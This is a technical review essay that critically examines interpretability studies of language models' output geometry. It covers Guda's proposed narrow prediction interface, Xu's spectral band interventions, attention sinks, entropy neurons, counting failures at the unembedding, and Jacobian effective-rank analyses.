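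The ratio also depends on the number of dimensions, even when nothing is folded. For 224 points from a standard Gaussian distribution, it is roughly 0.45 in four dimensions, 0.65 in ten and 0.85 in 45. Much of the change from D to F therefore comes from their different numbers of dimensions. On the constrained questions, the instruction-tuned models had ratios of 0.21 to 0.27 in D, well below 0.45, so D does contain clusters. But each question in that set has 16 versions, and a prompt's eighth-nearest neighbor is often another version of the same question.

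Guda compared the gradient with a control that divides the state into parts of matching rank, ordered by variance alone, without first removing the prediction direction. The control reproduced on average 80% of the gradient on the constrained set, 71% on the open-ended set and 46% on the diverse set. Guda's gradient was steeper than the control's in all 30 combinations of model and prompt set, and 1.6 to 8.1 times as steep on the diverse set. With a common rank of 31, the averages fell slightly, to 78%, 67% and 43%.

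This is the paper's best evidence that the procedure finds something an ordinary principal component analysis misses, but it doesn't show that the prediction direction is responsible. The procedure removes a different direction from each prompt, while the control removes none, and Guda notes that the two also differ in how they form their parts. Removing another token's row or a random direction from each prompt might also steepen the gradient, but Guda has not tried either. The gap was widest on the diverse set, where the predicted tokens probably vary most and the procedure therefore removes the most varied directions.

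### The reversal in F

In D, prompts from the same group point in more similar directions than prompts from different groups. In F, at about 70% depth, this pattern was reversed in 27 of 30 combinations of model and prompt set, with same-group prompts less similar than prompts from different groups. The reversal appeared in all 30 when Guda also removed the highest-variance directions within F. Guda calls this result surprising. F has the least variance per dimension, so one would expect the difference to fade to zero there.

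Guda suggests that F compensates for differences in D and S. Prompts in the same group must end up with similar logits, so if their D and S parts differ, their F parts must differ in a way that cancels this out. The paper lists the reversal among the findings that don't follow automatically from the decomposition.

Yet removing the main differences between groups can by itself produce a reversal. Suppose there are two groups of two prompts each, with states (5, 1) and (5, −1) in one group and (−5, 1) and (−5, −1) in the other. The first principal axis is horizontal and separates the groups. Removing it leaves the values 1 and −1 in each group. The two states in each group now point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, while the cosines between groups average zero because half are 1 and half are −1.

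The same thing happens with larger groups. If D and S contain all the differences between group averages, then in F every group has the same average as the whole set. After subtracting that common average, the vectors in each group sum to zero. If they have equal lengths, the average cosine within a group of m prompts is −1/(m − 1), while the average between groups is zero. A large component shared by all prompts would raise all the cosines, but those within groups would still be lower on average than those between groups.

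This account fits several details of the results:

- The average cosine would be −0.07 for groups of 16, −0.14 for groups of eight and −0.33 for groups of four. In the highest-variance part of F, Guda found average effects of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.44 on the sets with these group sizes. The two scales are different, so only the order is comparable. Guda attributes the increase to the growing diversity of the prompts.
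- Twelve groups differ along at most 11 directions, and on the open-ended set D has 12. D alone can therefore absorb the differences between groups, and S should already show the reversal. It did so in seven of ten models. On the other two sets, D has too few directions to absorb all the group differences, and S showed no reversal in any model.
- All three exceptions in F were on the constrained set, where the expected effect is smallest and where D and S together have only about 14 directions for 13 group differences.

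Real group differences won't fit perfectly into D and S, so this calculation can't establish the full size of the effect, and some compensation may also occur. But one should expect a reversal from this procedure. In the forum post, Guda says that nothing in the experiments explains the reversal, and offers compensation as only one possibility.

### The link to the readout

Guda uses the base models to argue that the narrow interface comes from the architecture. Their D averaged 4.9 on the constrained questions, ranging from 2.9 to 7.2, so the low dimension is present before instruction tuning. Tuning separated the groups more clearly in D and clustered its points more tightly, but didn't systematically change its dimension. However, base models have already been pretrained, and Guda tested no untrained models and no models with a different kind of readout. The results don't establish whether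 the low dimension comes from the architecture, the pretraining or the choice of prompts.

The paper is inconsistent about how much the readout explains. According to its discussion, the interface "appears to be an architectural bottleneck imposed by linear readout", but the appendices describe the argument as a heuristic that doesn't yield the measured dimensions. Guda is more cautious in the forum post, treating the signal-to-noise explanation as an open question and writing that the reason for the insensitivity to width is still unclear.

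All these measurements come from a single researcher, Guda, who has published the code and prompts so that others can repeat them. Guda most wants others to try to disprove the claim that the interface stays narrow in much wider models. An Anthropic study by Gurnee and colleagues also found a small "workspace-like" structure inside a much larger remainder. They located it by its causal influence on the output, and only in the middle layers, so Guda considers the two results hard to compare. Their overall shape is similar, but the Anthropic study does not replicate Guda's dimension counts or their supposed cause.

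The paper also infers that, if outputs reflect only a narrow interface, evaluating AI systems by their outputs would reveal a shrinking share of what happens inside them as they get larger. In the post, Guda calls this step a conjecture because the experiments measured how much disrupting a part of the state changes the output, not whether that part's content can be read from the output. Disrupting F had the largest effect, even though the decomposition places F farthest from the prediction.

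## What happens when the final hidden state is changed

Interventions can show which directions the prediction depends on, information that dimension counts don't provide. An intervention on the final hidden state is the easiest to interpret because no later layer can compensate for it. If the experimenter also holds the scale of the final normalization fixed, the logits change linearly with the hidden state, and the effect of a change in any direction can be calculated from the weights.

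Xu used this setting to test a natural assumption about causal bottlenecks, that the directions the unembedding amplifies least also matter least.

### How the test works

Xu folds the normalization weights γ into the unembedding and removes the part of every logit change that all tokens share. Xu then sorts the singular directions from most to least amplified and divides them into twenty bands of equal size. In Llama-3.1-8B, each band has about 205 of the 4,096 directions.

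Xu tests a band by replacing the state's component in that band with the average component from a separate set of documents. This removes whatever distinguished the document within the band and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. For comparison, Xu makes the same replacement in eight random subspaces of the same dimension and rescales each resulting change to the length of the band's change.

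Two numbers describe the result. Write δℓ for the change in the logits, after subtracting its average over all tokens:

D = ‖δℓ‖²

K = KL(p‖p′)

D is the logit distance and K the prediction change. For small changes, K is approximately

F = ½ Σ pᵢ(δℓᵢ − m)², where m = Σ pᵢδℓᵢ

This is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability, whereas D gives every token the same weight.

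Suppose a model splits its prediction almost evenly between "cup" and "glass", and a change raises the logit of "cup" by 0.2 and lowers that of "glass" by 0.2. Then D = 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and F = ½(0.5 · 0.2² + 0.5 · 0.2²) = 0.02 nats. Other changes with the same logit distance have almost no effect:

| Change in the logits | D | F (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| "cup" up 0.2, "glass" down 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
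| "cup" and "glass" both up 0.2 | 0.08 | under 0.0000001 |
| one token up 0.2, another down 0.2, each with a probability of one in a million | 0.08 | under 0.0000001 |

The strength of amplification cancels out of the ratio F/D. A step of length ε along the i-th singular direction changes the logits by εσᵢaᵢ, where aᵢ is a pattern of length 1 over the vocabulary. Both F and D contain the factor ε²σᵢ², so

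F/D = ½ Varₚ(aᵢ)

where the variance again weights tokens by probability. The ratio is large when the likely tokens differ strongly along a direction that hardly separates the rest of the vocabulary. Xu computes it for every band, divides it by the value for random changes, and calls the resulting curve the consequence spectrum.

### The weakest 5% of directions

Xu tested ten base models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Xu ran each model on 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens, using 512 to compute the averages and the other 1,024 to measure the effects on the prediction of the 129th token.

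Changes in the weakest band produced a logit distance D only 0.09 to 0.29 times as large as random changes of equal length did, but the change in the prediction, K, was several times as large in every model. Per unit of logit distance, the weakest band changed the prediction 12 to 38 times as much as random changes did, while most other bands were within about a factor of two of random. Replacing the weakest band's component changed the top token in 25 to 48% of documents, compared with 10 to 29% for random changes.

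The pattern also held at earlier positions, on computer code and in two instruction-tuned models. Only one of the 56 combinations of model, text and position, Qwen3-8B at the eighth token of code, failed the equal-length comparison.

The effects behind these averages varied widely between documents. Changing the weakest band altered predictions more per unit of logit distance than random changes did in 83–93% of documents, but it altered them more in total in only 47–68%. The median document's loss rose about as much as it did under random changes of the same size. The 10% of documents with the largest excess loss over random changes accounted for 63–115% of the total excess. This share can exceed 100% because the excess was negative in many other documents.

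### Differences between the leading candidates

Xu explains the effect in terms of the two most likely tokens, whose log-odds depend on the difference between their unembedding vectors. A random 5% of directions would contain 5% of that difference's squared length on average, but the weakest band contained several times as much. For two tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, the band contained less than 5%.

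Much of this gap arises because likely tokens tend to be common. When Xu drew pairs of tokens according to how often the model predicts them, the weakest band held 7.2 to 10.8 times as much of their difference as it did for random pairs. For the actual leading pair, the share was higher by a further factor of 1.29 to 1.59. The excess loss appeared only in groups of documents where the leading pair's share was above 5%.

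Xu got more direct evidence by replacing the weakest-band component of one document's state with that of a second document, whose top token was the first document's runner-up. In nine of the ten models, the swap closed a median of 15–54% of the gap between the two documents' log-odds, beyond what random replacements of equal length closed. The result for Qwen3-8B was uncertain.

The band does more than shift probability between "cup" and "glass". The swap moved the log-odds no more than the band's share of the difference would predict. When Xu split up the excess prediction change, the largest part in most models (44–64%) came from probability moving between the leading pair and all other tokens, while movement within the pair made up 27–51%.

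### Removing directions from the output layer

Replacing the final hidden state's components along a set of directions with their averages is equivalent to using a lower-rank unembedding with a corrected bias. Low-rank compression usually drops the directions with the smallest singular values, since this minimizes the error in the matrix. Xu removed the 5%, 10% and 20% of directions with the smallest singular values, without retraining. This raised the loss more than removing the same number of random directions, in all ten models and at every level. At 20%, the difference was between 0.11 and 1.24 nats.

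Ranking the same singular directions by their expected effect on the prediction solved the problem. At 20%, the loss rose by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than it did with random removal. A method adapted from the compression technique SVD-LLM did better still in most models, although it minimizes error in the logits and ignores the probabilities. It accounts for how much real states vary along each direction. The damage therefore comes from ranking directions by amplification alone.

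Other researchers have reported that such removals do little harm. Xu reports that Hu and colleagues found that removing the weakest 5% left the ranks of the leading tokens unchanged, and that Joshi and colleagues found that removing 5–15% left task accuracy largely unchanged. When Xu repeated Hu and colleagues' removal in Llama-3.1-8B, the top token stayed first in only 47% of documents, compared with 68% after random removals of equal length. The studies differ in their prompts and scoring, and task accuracy can stay the same while many individual predictions change.

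### The weakest band and attention sinks

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, had earlier divided the unembedding of LLaMA-2 models into twenty bands and removed the weakest ones from the residual stream after one layer at a time. Cancedda started from an idea close to Guda's, that models might keep long-range information in weakly amplified directions, where it would interfere less with predicting the next token. Removing the weakest 5% after an early layer raised the loss sharply, but mostly not because long-range information was lost.

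Attention heads distribute a fixed total of attention, and a head with nothing useful to read puts the surplus on the first token, called an attention sink. In LLaMA-2 13B, an early MLP layer adds a very large vector to this token's state, and the vector lies almost entirely in the weakest 5% of directions. Cancedda tested the vector's importance by exchanging the weakest components between texts at the same position instead of deleting them. The first token's state is the same in every text, so the exchange left it intact, and the sharp rise in loss caused by deletion disappeared. Deleting the components from the first token alone brought the rise back. As long as the weakest 5% stayed in place, removing another 25% of the directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74 nats.

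Attention sinks can't explain damage from changes made after the last layer, because no attention follows. But in Cancedda's results for the final layers, removing the weakest band still does more damage than removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. That comparison didn't control for the length of the change to the hidden state. Xu has since confirmed the effect at equal length, using Cancedda's version of the band. Across the ten models, predictions changed 3.9 to 11.2 times as much as they did with random changes.

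### Neurons that change confidence

Directions that the unembedding amplifies only weakly can also affect the prediction through the normalization. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies entropy neurons, which sit in the last MLP layer and have large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, six such neurons write almost exclusively into the dozen or so directions that have almost no effect on the logits through the unembedding. These directions are the reason the model's logits appeared to have 757 dimensions instead of 768.

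Writing to a direction that the unembedding ignores makes the state longer, so the normalization divides the other coordinates by a larger number. Suppose the toy model has a third coordinate that the unembedding ignores. The state (7, 1, 0) gives "cup" a probability of 0.57 and "glass" 0.35. If a neuron adds 7 to the third coordinate, RMSNorm shrinks the other two to 71% of their previous normalized values, and the probabilities become 0.51 and 0.36. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the model is less confident.

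Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing neurons at their average activation, once with the LayerNorm scale free to change and once with it held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, holding the scale constant made no significant difference. For the six entropy neurons, it removed much of their effect on the loss. The researchers found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and LLaMA-2 models. Baroni and colleagues later confirmed the mechanism in GPT-2 by finding that these neurons were inactive in their models without LayerNorm.

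Xu held the scale fixed, so this mechanism can't explain the results in the weakest band. When Xu let the normalization recompute the scale, changes in that band still affected predictions more than random changes did. Stolfo and colleagues also studied a narrower range, the weakest 1–2% of directions, while Xu's 5% band consists mostly of directions with weak but real amplification. Their mean squared singular value is 31–41% of the average over all directions.

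### Counts that the digit tokens don't read

Language models often fail to count a few items in a short text. Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues traced single-digit counts from the embedding to the output in *The Unembedding Bottleneck* (ICML 2026). A linear classifier could recover the right count from the last layer, but the unembedding vectors of the digit tokens were orthogonal to the subspace that held it. A correction to the unembedding that changed about 0.001% of the parameters improved accuracy by up to 80% across six models.

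Despite the study's title, the output layer has plenty of room for the count. Suppose the state holds the count c along one direction and a constant 1 along another. Give digit k the row (k, −k²/2), and its logit is

kc − k²/2 = c²/2 − (c − k)²/2

which is highest when k equals c. If c is 3, the digits 2, 3 and 4 get logits of 4, 4.5 and 4. Two dimensions are enough for all nine digits, and these models have thousands. Basri and Jacobs's bounds support the same conclusion, since even a random unembedding can give accurate probabilities to the most likely tokens. Sunnam and colleagues' correction also added no dimensions to the hidden state. The problem is misalignment: the count lies along directions that the digit tokens' rows don't use.

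*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) reports similar geometry. In Qwen3-8B, a linear probe recovered the count almost perfectly, but its direction had an average absolute cosine of 0.016 with the number tokens' vectors, about the same as a random direction (0.013). A probe for the token the model was about to predict reached 0.115, so high dimensionality doesn't prevent alignment.

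Orthogonality to a probe is weaker evidence than it appears, though. Suppose a state is (c + n, n), where c is the count and n is unrelated noise. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so it points along (1, −1). A token with the row (1, 1) is orthogonal to the probe, but its logit is c + 2n, which still rises with the count, although the noise makes it unreliable. Garcia also measured the direction in which the average state moves as the count changes, which is more closely connected to the logits. Its cosine was 0.038, still small but about three times the random value.

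Garcia then retrained only the nine digit rows. Accuracy at counting items in a passage rose from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among the nine digits, but it was 0% when the model could generate any text. With a small update to the attention layers, accuracy in free generation reached 83.1%, which suggests that the output layer is only part of the problem.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, locates a counting failure before the output layer. In three small Llama and Qwen models that miscounted repeated words, an MLP layer about 85–93% of the way through the network wrote a wrong number into the residual stream, although the right count remained decodable. Separating the words with commas instead of spaces gave the right answer in two of the three models. The unembedding was the same with either separator,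 so in those two models it can produce the right count when the late layers supply it in a usable form.

### Amplification, variance and a narrow readout

Variance is no better than amplification as a guide to a direction's importance. In Qwen3-8B, two of the 205 directions in the weakest band have singular values close to zero, so changes along them have almost no direct effect on the logits. Yet these two directions carried an average of 43% of the squared length of the band's changes. After Xu excluded the near-zero directions in both Qwen models, the band's prediction change rose from 3.5 to 7.7 times that of random changes in one model and from 4.1 to 8.5 times in the other.

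Xu also tested changes along the directions in which states vary most, using as many directions as a band has dimensions. These changed the prediction 2.0 to 7.6 times as much as random changes of the same length, but mainly because they moved the logits farther. Per unit of logit distance, they had only 0.4 to 2.5 times the effect of random changes.

These results support the objection that sorting directions by variance, as Guda does, doesn't find the ones the readout depends on. They also show that a change outside the strongly amplified directions can be harmful even when, as in Guda's bound, it moves the logits only a little.

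The results don't rule out a narrow region of some other kind. Removing the most amplified band raised the loss by 0.60 to 1.75 nats, and removing the least amplified one raised it by 0.17 to 1.23 nats, so predictions depend on directions at both ends of the spectrum. A few dozen directions could include some from each end, and different documents could rely on different ones. Xu removed at most 20% of the directions at once. If a region of 20 dimensions were enough for Llama-3.1-8B, the model would have to work with more than 99% of its directions replaced.

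## What happens when earlier layers are changed

Guda ran a similar experiment, but early in the network. At a single layer, Guda scrambled F, which is almost the whole residual stream, and left only the prediction interface intact. This interface consists of P, the prediction direction, and D and S, the directions along which prompts differ most.

Changing an earlier layer can show whether the information in one region is also available elsewhere, which a change after the last layer cannot show. However, later layers can amplify or repair the earlier change.

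### One change in an early layer

The first experiment used 40 of the constrained questions and ten instruction-tuned models. Guda changed the state once, about 12.5% of the way through the network (layer 4 of 32 in Llama 8B), and measured how much the next-token distribution changed. Guda randomly rotated each of P, D and S within its own directions in one test and halved its length in another. For F, Guda halved the length in one test, and in the other kept the length but scrambled the coordinates by permuting them and flipping signs at random.

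| Change | Average KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| F scrambled | 2.846 |
| D rotated | 0.052 |
| F halved | 0.047 |
| S rotated | 0.038 |
| D halved | 0.010 |
| S halved | 0.005 |
| P halved | 0.001 |
| P rotated | 0.000 |

Rotating P was a check on the procedure, since nothing can rotate within a single dimension. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 90% and "No" 10%, a divergence of 0.052 nats could mean that "Yes" falls to 78%, and a divergence of 2.846 nats could mean that it falls to 3%.

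Guda reports that scrambling F has 50 to 1,000 times the effect of changing D or S. Much of this difference comes from F's size. In a model of width 4,096, F has about 4,080 directions and D has about four, so the effect per direction is roughly 19 times as large for D.

F also contains most of what the states have in common, because D and S only cover directions along which prompts differ. Scrambling F therefore moves a large constant component, including any massive activations, into directions where later layers don't normally receive it. The damage shows that these models can't predict from an intact interface alone at this depth, but it doesn't measure how much information about the individual prompt F holds.

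Scrambling F had 60 times the effect of halving it, which Guda takes as evidence that direction matters more than length. But scrambling also changes the state much more than halving does. Suppose F has length 20 and the rest of the state has length 4. Scrambling F turns the state by about 88 degrees, while halving F turns it by only about 10 degrees, and the next normalization restores the state's length. Vardhan and Teja avoided this mismatch by comparing changes that moved the state by equal distances.

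### What later layers repair

Guda also followed the rotated D component through the rest of the network. At the layer of the intervention, the rotation turned it by 100.5 to 103.5 degrees. By the second-to-last layer, its angle from the unchanged run had shrunk to between 0.2 and 1.7 degrees in the seven dense models, which use all their weights for every token. In the other three models, which are mixtures of experts and send each token through only some of their subnetworks, the angle had shrunk to 1.8, 4.3 and 4.7 degrees. On the diverse prompts, the angle in GPT-OSS 120B shrank only to 30 degrees.

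The rotation scrambles D's information without deleting it, but the later layers cannot unscramble it because Guda drew the rotation at random after training. If those layers really restored D's content, it must have come from somewhere else, such as other directions of the same state or, through attention, other positions that still held it. The computation would then not have to pass through D at that depth.

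A smaller angle alone doesn't prove that later layers removed the disturbance, because Guda measured the angle along D's original directions while the residual stream kept growing. Suppose D has length 1 and the rotation moves it by a distance of 1.55. If later layers add the same vector of length 100 along these directions in the runs with and without the rotation, the angle falls below 1 degree even though the disturbance is unchanged.

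The last layer gives some reason to suspect such dilution. In Mistral 7B, the angle between the two runs was 0.59 degrees at the second-to-last layer and 39.48 degrees at the last. A surviving disturbance would become visible again if the last layer removed a large component that the two runs shared. Guda excludes the last layer on the grounds that the projection to the vocabulary inflates all disturbances uniformly, but that projection acts only after the final hidden state, and stretching both runs equally wouldn't change the angle between them.

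The small effect on the output is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how the angle shrank. Rotating D changed the prediction by 0.052 nats on average, with a standard deviation across models of about 0.10 nats, so a few models probably account for most of that average. Either the later layers had another source for D's content, or the prediction hardly depended on it. Either way, the computation doesn't have to pass through D at 12.5% depth. It could still pass through a narrow region later in the network, or through one made up of other directions.

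### Repeated changes during generation

Guda then moved the intervention to about 70% depth, where fewer layers remain to repair it, and applied the same random rotation at every generation step. Each of the ten models continued 80 story openings by 64 tokens each, always choosing the most likely next token. D had 12 directions in this experiment and S had 16. Guda also rotated a random subspace of 12 directions and the next cut after S, which consists of the 33 to 51 directions of highest variance within F.

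The table gives the average position of the first token that differed from the unchanged output, counting the first generated token as 0. The average for the random subspace comes from Guda's forum post.

| Rotated directions | First changed token | Outputs changed at token 0 | Changed task framing | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.17 | 64.0% | 42.3% | 6.1% |
| S | 5.63 | 28.2% | 8.8% | 4.0% |
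| Next cut, within F | 6.52 | 23.1% | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Random | 22.86 | not given | 1.5% | 2.1% |

A changed task framing means the model gave a different kind of response. In one example from the diverse prompts, Llama 8B normally completed a sentence about consciousness. With D rotated, it said the user's question seemed incomplete. With S rotated, it repeated the first 25 tokens of its normal answer and then discussed the "hard problem" of consciousness. The 42.3% figure is a share of the 577 outputs Guda classified in this condition. As a share of all 800 outputs, it is 30.5%.

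Rotating twelve directions out of thousands can thus change almost every output. Only 1.7% of the classified outputs stayed equivalent when Guda rotated D, compared with 67.2% for the random subspace. But the random subspace matched D only in its number of directions. D consists of the directions with the most variance, so rotating it moves the state much farther. If D held half the variance of a 4,096-dimensional state, 12 random directions would hold about 0.3% of it, and rotating them would move the varying part of the state only about a thirteenth as far. Xu designed the equal-length controls to remove this difference.

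The delays similarly don't establish Guda's suggestion that models keep directions that affect the next token separate from those that affect later ones, because a weaker disturbance would also take longer to change the output. If every step had the same chance of changing the token, a 46% chance would give an average delay of 1.17 tokens, 15% would give 5.63, and 13% would give 6.52. S could therefore produce a late change without containing anything specifically about later tokens. Chances that vary between prompts could explain why the shares at token 0 are higher than these percentages.

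In all ten models, rotating D changed the output earlier, on average, than rotating S did. In GPT-OSS 120B, however, rotating S changed the first token in 36% of outputs, compared with 29% for D.

### The part of the state that changes with every token

Guda's results show that the narrow interface is not a causal bottleneck at 70% depth. If it were, changing F, which is everything outside the interface, would barely affect the output. On the diverse prompts, scrambling F once at this depth changed the first generated token in 83.3% of cases. Most outputs stayed coherent but continued differently.

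A second test avoids sending the constant part of F into unfamiliar directions. At every step, Guda replaced F with its value from the previous step and kept the rest of the state current. All outputs in all ten models diverged by the second generated token. Guda also tried values from two, three and five steps earlier in two of the models, with the same result.

The old F was a realistic vector because it came from the same text, but it came from the wrong point in that text. The up-to-date interface couldn't make up for the outdated F. A likely reason is that Guda chose D and S by comparing the last tokens of different prompts. A model writing a text also has to distinguish each step from the one before, and the information for that can lie along other directions.

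Guda looked for these directions using a principal component analysis of how F changes from token to token during generation. The analysis kept 64 directions in nine models and 10 in Mistral 7B. Rotating these directions at every step made 92.3% of the classified outputs incoherent. The rate was 100% in six models and ranged from 58.8 to 97.5% in the other four. Given the first line of a recipe, Mixtral produced broken words and repeated fragments.

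The experiment had no random control with 64 directions, and it again used directions chosen for their high variance. A continuation of 64 tokens can vary along at most 63 directions, so 64 directions may cover almost everything that changes during one text. The result shows that generation depends heavily on directions outside the proposed interface, but not that 64 fixed directions would be enough for all texts.

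Guda agrees that F is essential to the computation and claims only that the readout is narrow. The tests at 70% depth can't refute that claim, because the remaining layers could move information from F into a small region before the output. They do show that D and S are not a sufficient summary of the state at the depth where Guda tested them.

### How sensitivity narrows across layers

These interventions made large changes to a few chosen parts of the state. For very small changes, one can calculate the effect of every direction at once. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. For each layer they computed a Jacobian, a d-by-d matrix of derivatives that turns a small change in the layer's input into the resulting change in its output. In a model with 32 layers, the product

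M = J₃₁ · J₃₀ ⋯ J₀

turns a small change before the first layer into a change in the final hidden state.

The singular values σᵢ of M are the factors by which it stretches orthogonal directions. To count the directions that matter, they used the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσₖ²

If M stretches k directions equally and removes all others, the effective rank is k.

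In Llama, the effective rank was 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. In Gemma, it was 5.9 for all 42 layers. OLMo's developers publish checkpoints from training, so the trained network could be compared with the untrained one. The effective rank of the full product was 326 before training and about 42 afterward.

Fernando and Guitchounts describe OLMo's drop as two orders of magnitude, but it is that large only when comparing the trained full product with the untrained last layer alone, which had an effective rank of 4,006. Comparing the two full products gives a factor of about eight. For these products they kept only the 512 largest singular values, so no effective rank could exceed 512, and the untrained value may be too low. The same limit applies to Llama's value of 436.

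#### A learned narrowing

The difference between the two OLMo checkpoints suggests that training causes most of the narrowing, since both have the same architecture and the same shape of output layer. Fernando and Guitchounts also traced it to a particular property of the trained Jacobians. A small matrix shows the idea:

(1, 10)
(0, 1)

The matrix [[1, 10], [0, 1]] stretches some vectors and shrinks others, even though both its eigenvalues are 1. It adds 10 times the second coordinate to the first, so (0, 1) becomes (10, 1). Its singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1, and its effective rank is almost exactly 1. Replacing the 10 with zero raises the effective rank to 2 and leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

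Fernando and Guitchounts removed the corresponding part from every layer's Jacobian while keeping the eigenvalues. In this calculation, Llama's effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4. Doubling that part lowered the effective rank to 2.5, and replacing it with random numbers of the same overall size raised it to 216. The narrowing therefore depends on a learned pattern of connections between directions, and the size of those connections can't explain it.

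It is less clear that the output layer causes this pattern. M ends at the final hidden state, before the unembedding, and the effective rank falls most steeply in the early layers. But the training loss passes through the unembedding, so the unembedding could still influence what the early layers learn. Comparing one architecture before and after training can't test whether it does.

#### Whether only seven directions survive

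The effective rank weights each direction by its squared singular value, so it doesn't support Fernando and Guitchounts's statement that, of Llama's 4,096 input directions, "only about seven survive end-to-end". If a network amplified seven directions 1,000 times and passed on the other 4,089 unchanged, its effective rank would be 7.1 without weakening any direction. In the two-by-two example, the effective rank is close to 1, but one can still recover both input coordinates exactly from the output.

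Strong amplification matters because normalization shrinks a disturbance when the rest of the state has grown. But small differences can still affect a prediction, as Xu's results for weakly amplified directions show. Effective rank measures how unevenly M stretches the state, but it doesn't give a threshold below which a direction stops mattering.

Each Jacobian also describes only tiny changes around a particular state, and the sensitive directions can differ between texts. Fernando and Guitchounts computed 1,000 Jacobians per layer, one for each WikiText sample, and averaged them for much of their analysis, including the experiments on the connections between directions. If a direction raises a coordinate in half the texts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero even though it changes that coordinate in every text.

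Another limitation is that Fernando and Guitchounts computed each Jacobian by passing only the last token's state through the layer. Attention then always gives that token a weight of 1. In ordinary text, information from earlier tokens also reaches the last position, and changing the last token's state can change what the layer reads from them. Because the calculation leaves out both effects, it can't set the upper limit the researchers claim on how many features a forward pass carries from input to output.

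They cite work by Golden as independent support. Golden froze the nonlinear parts of Llama 3.2 3B at the values they took for a given input and found a cumulative stable rank of about 1 to 3. Stable rank also weights directions by their squared singular values, so it has the same problem. Together, the two studies make it plausible that trained networks amplify a few kinds of small disturbance much more than others. This is weaker than the claim that there is a seven-dimensional bottleneck.

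### The workspace of verbalizable representations

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used averaged Jacobians to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). Their Jacobian lens measures how internal activations causally affect eventual outputs, averaged across many contexts (Bownds, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). Unlike the logit lens, it corrects for the way representations change between layers.

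Averaging is less of a drawback here, because the aim is to find directions that have a similar effect in many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience, where a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for reasoning and report while most processing remains automatic. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. Its patterns are smaller in magnitude than the model's other representations.

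Causal tests connect the J-space to flexible reasoning. Once the concept "France" is active there, Anthropic's model Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When Gurnee and colleagues blocked Claude's use of the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. Fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts mostly don't involve the J-space.

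This last result suggests that the J-space is a small region that certain tasks need but much ordinary prediction can do without. If it were a bottleneck for every prediction, blocking it would have disrupted fluent text as well.

The J-space also cannot yet be equated with the prediction interface, which Guda defined by variance rather than by effect on the output. The two small regions could overlap heavily or hardly at all, and Guda leaves open how much they overlap.

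## Information that does not pass through the next-token prediction

A language model generates text one token at a time, and an internal state can affect a later token even if it has no effect on the next one. In a transformer, most of the information that one step contributes to later steps does not pass through the next-token prediction, so the output layer does not confine the whole computation.

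### Two routes from one step to the next

After a model chooses a token, it runs all its layers again at the new position. Its earlier computations can affect this run in two ways.

Attention is one way for information to reach later positions without passing through the next-token prediction. In every layer, the model multiplies the normalized residual stream at each position by learned matrices to get vectors called keys and values. An attention head at a later position uses the keys to compute a weight for each earlier position, then adds up the values using those weights. Keys and values never go through the unembedding. Llama-3.1-8B computes 1,024 key coordinates and 1,024 value coordinates in each of its 32 layers, or about a million bits per token at 16-bit precision.

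The other way is through the chosen token, whose embedding starts the residual stream at the next position. This token channel is the only route that passes through the unembedding. A token chosen from a vocabulary of V carries at most log₂(V) bits, or about 17 bits when V is 128,256, while a final hidden state with 4,096 coordinates takes up 65,536 bits at 16-bit precision. If the toy model of the first section picks "cup", the next step receives the same token whether "cup" had a probability of 53% or 99%, and whether or not "glass" came second.

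Comparing a million bits with 17 overstates the difference in one respect. Keys and values depend only on the text so far, so they contain no information about it that the tokens lack. They pass on the results of computation already done, which a model could repeat from the tokens.

Attention is also limited by depth, because each layer can read only what the layers below it computed at earlier positions. Layer 5, for example, can't read what layer 19 computed. A chain of dependent steps that relies on attention alone therefore can't be longer than the number of layers, however long the text is. No attention layer reads the final hidden state, so whatever the last layer adds can influence later steps only through the token. Because a token enters at the first layer, writing out intermediate steps lets a model continue a calculation beyond its depth. The token channel may therefore restrict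 long chains of reasoning, although it doesn't confine the rest of the computation.

Guda describes the complement as maintaining the state that eventually reaches the logits through the prediction interface. Because attention can carry information to later positions, these logits must include the ones at those positions. A narrow region before one prediction would limit only what the state contributes to that prediction.

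### Belief states

To predict a sequence well, a model may need to track distinctions that do not affect its prediction of the next token. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (Shai, Marzen et al., 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and that a 0 will follow it. An observer who sees 10 makes the same prediction for the next bit, but knows that if it is 0, a 1 will follow.

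The probabilities that the observer assigns to the hidden states of the process make up a belief state, written here as a row vector η. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix of probabilities of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another. After seeing x, the belief becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. If the hidden states are "about to emit the 0", "about to emit the 1" and "about to emit the random bit", the belief is (0, 0, 1) after 01 and (½, ½, 0) after 10.

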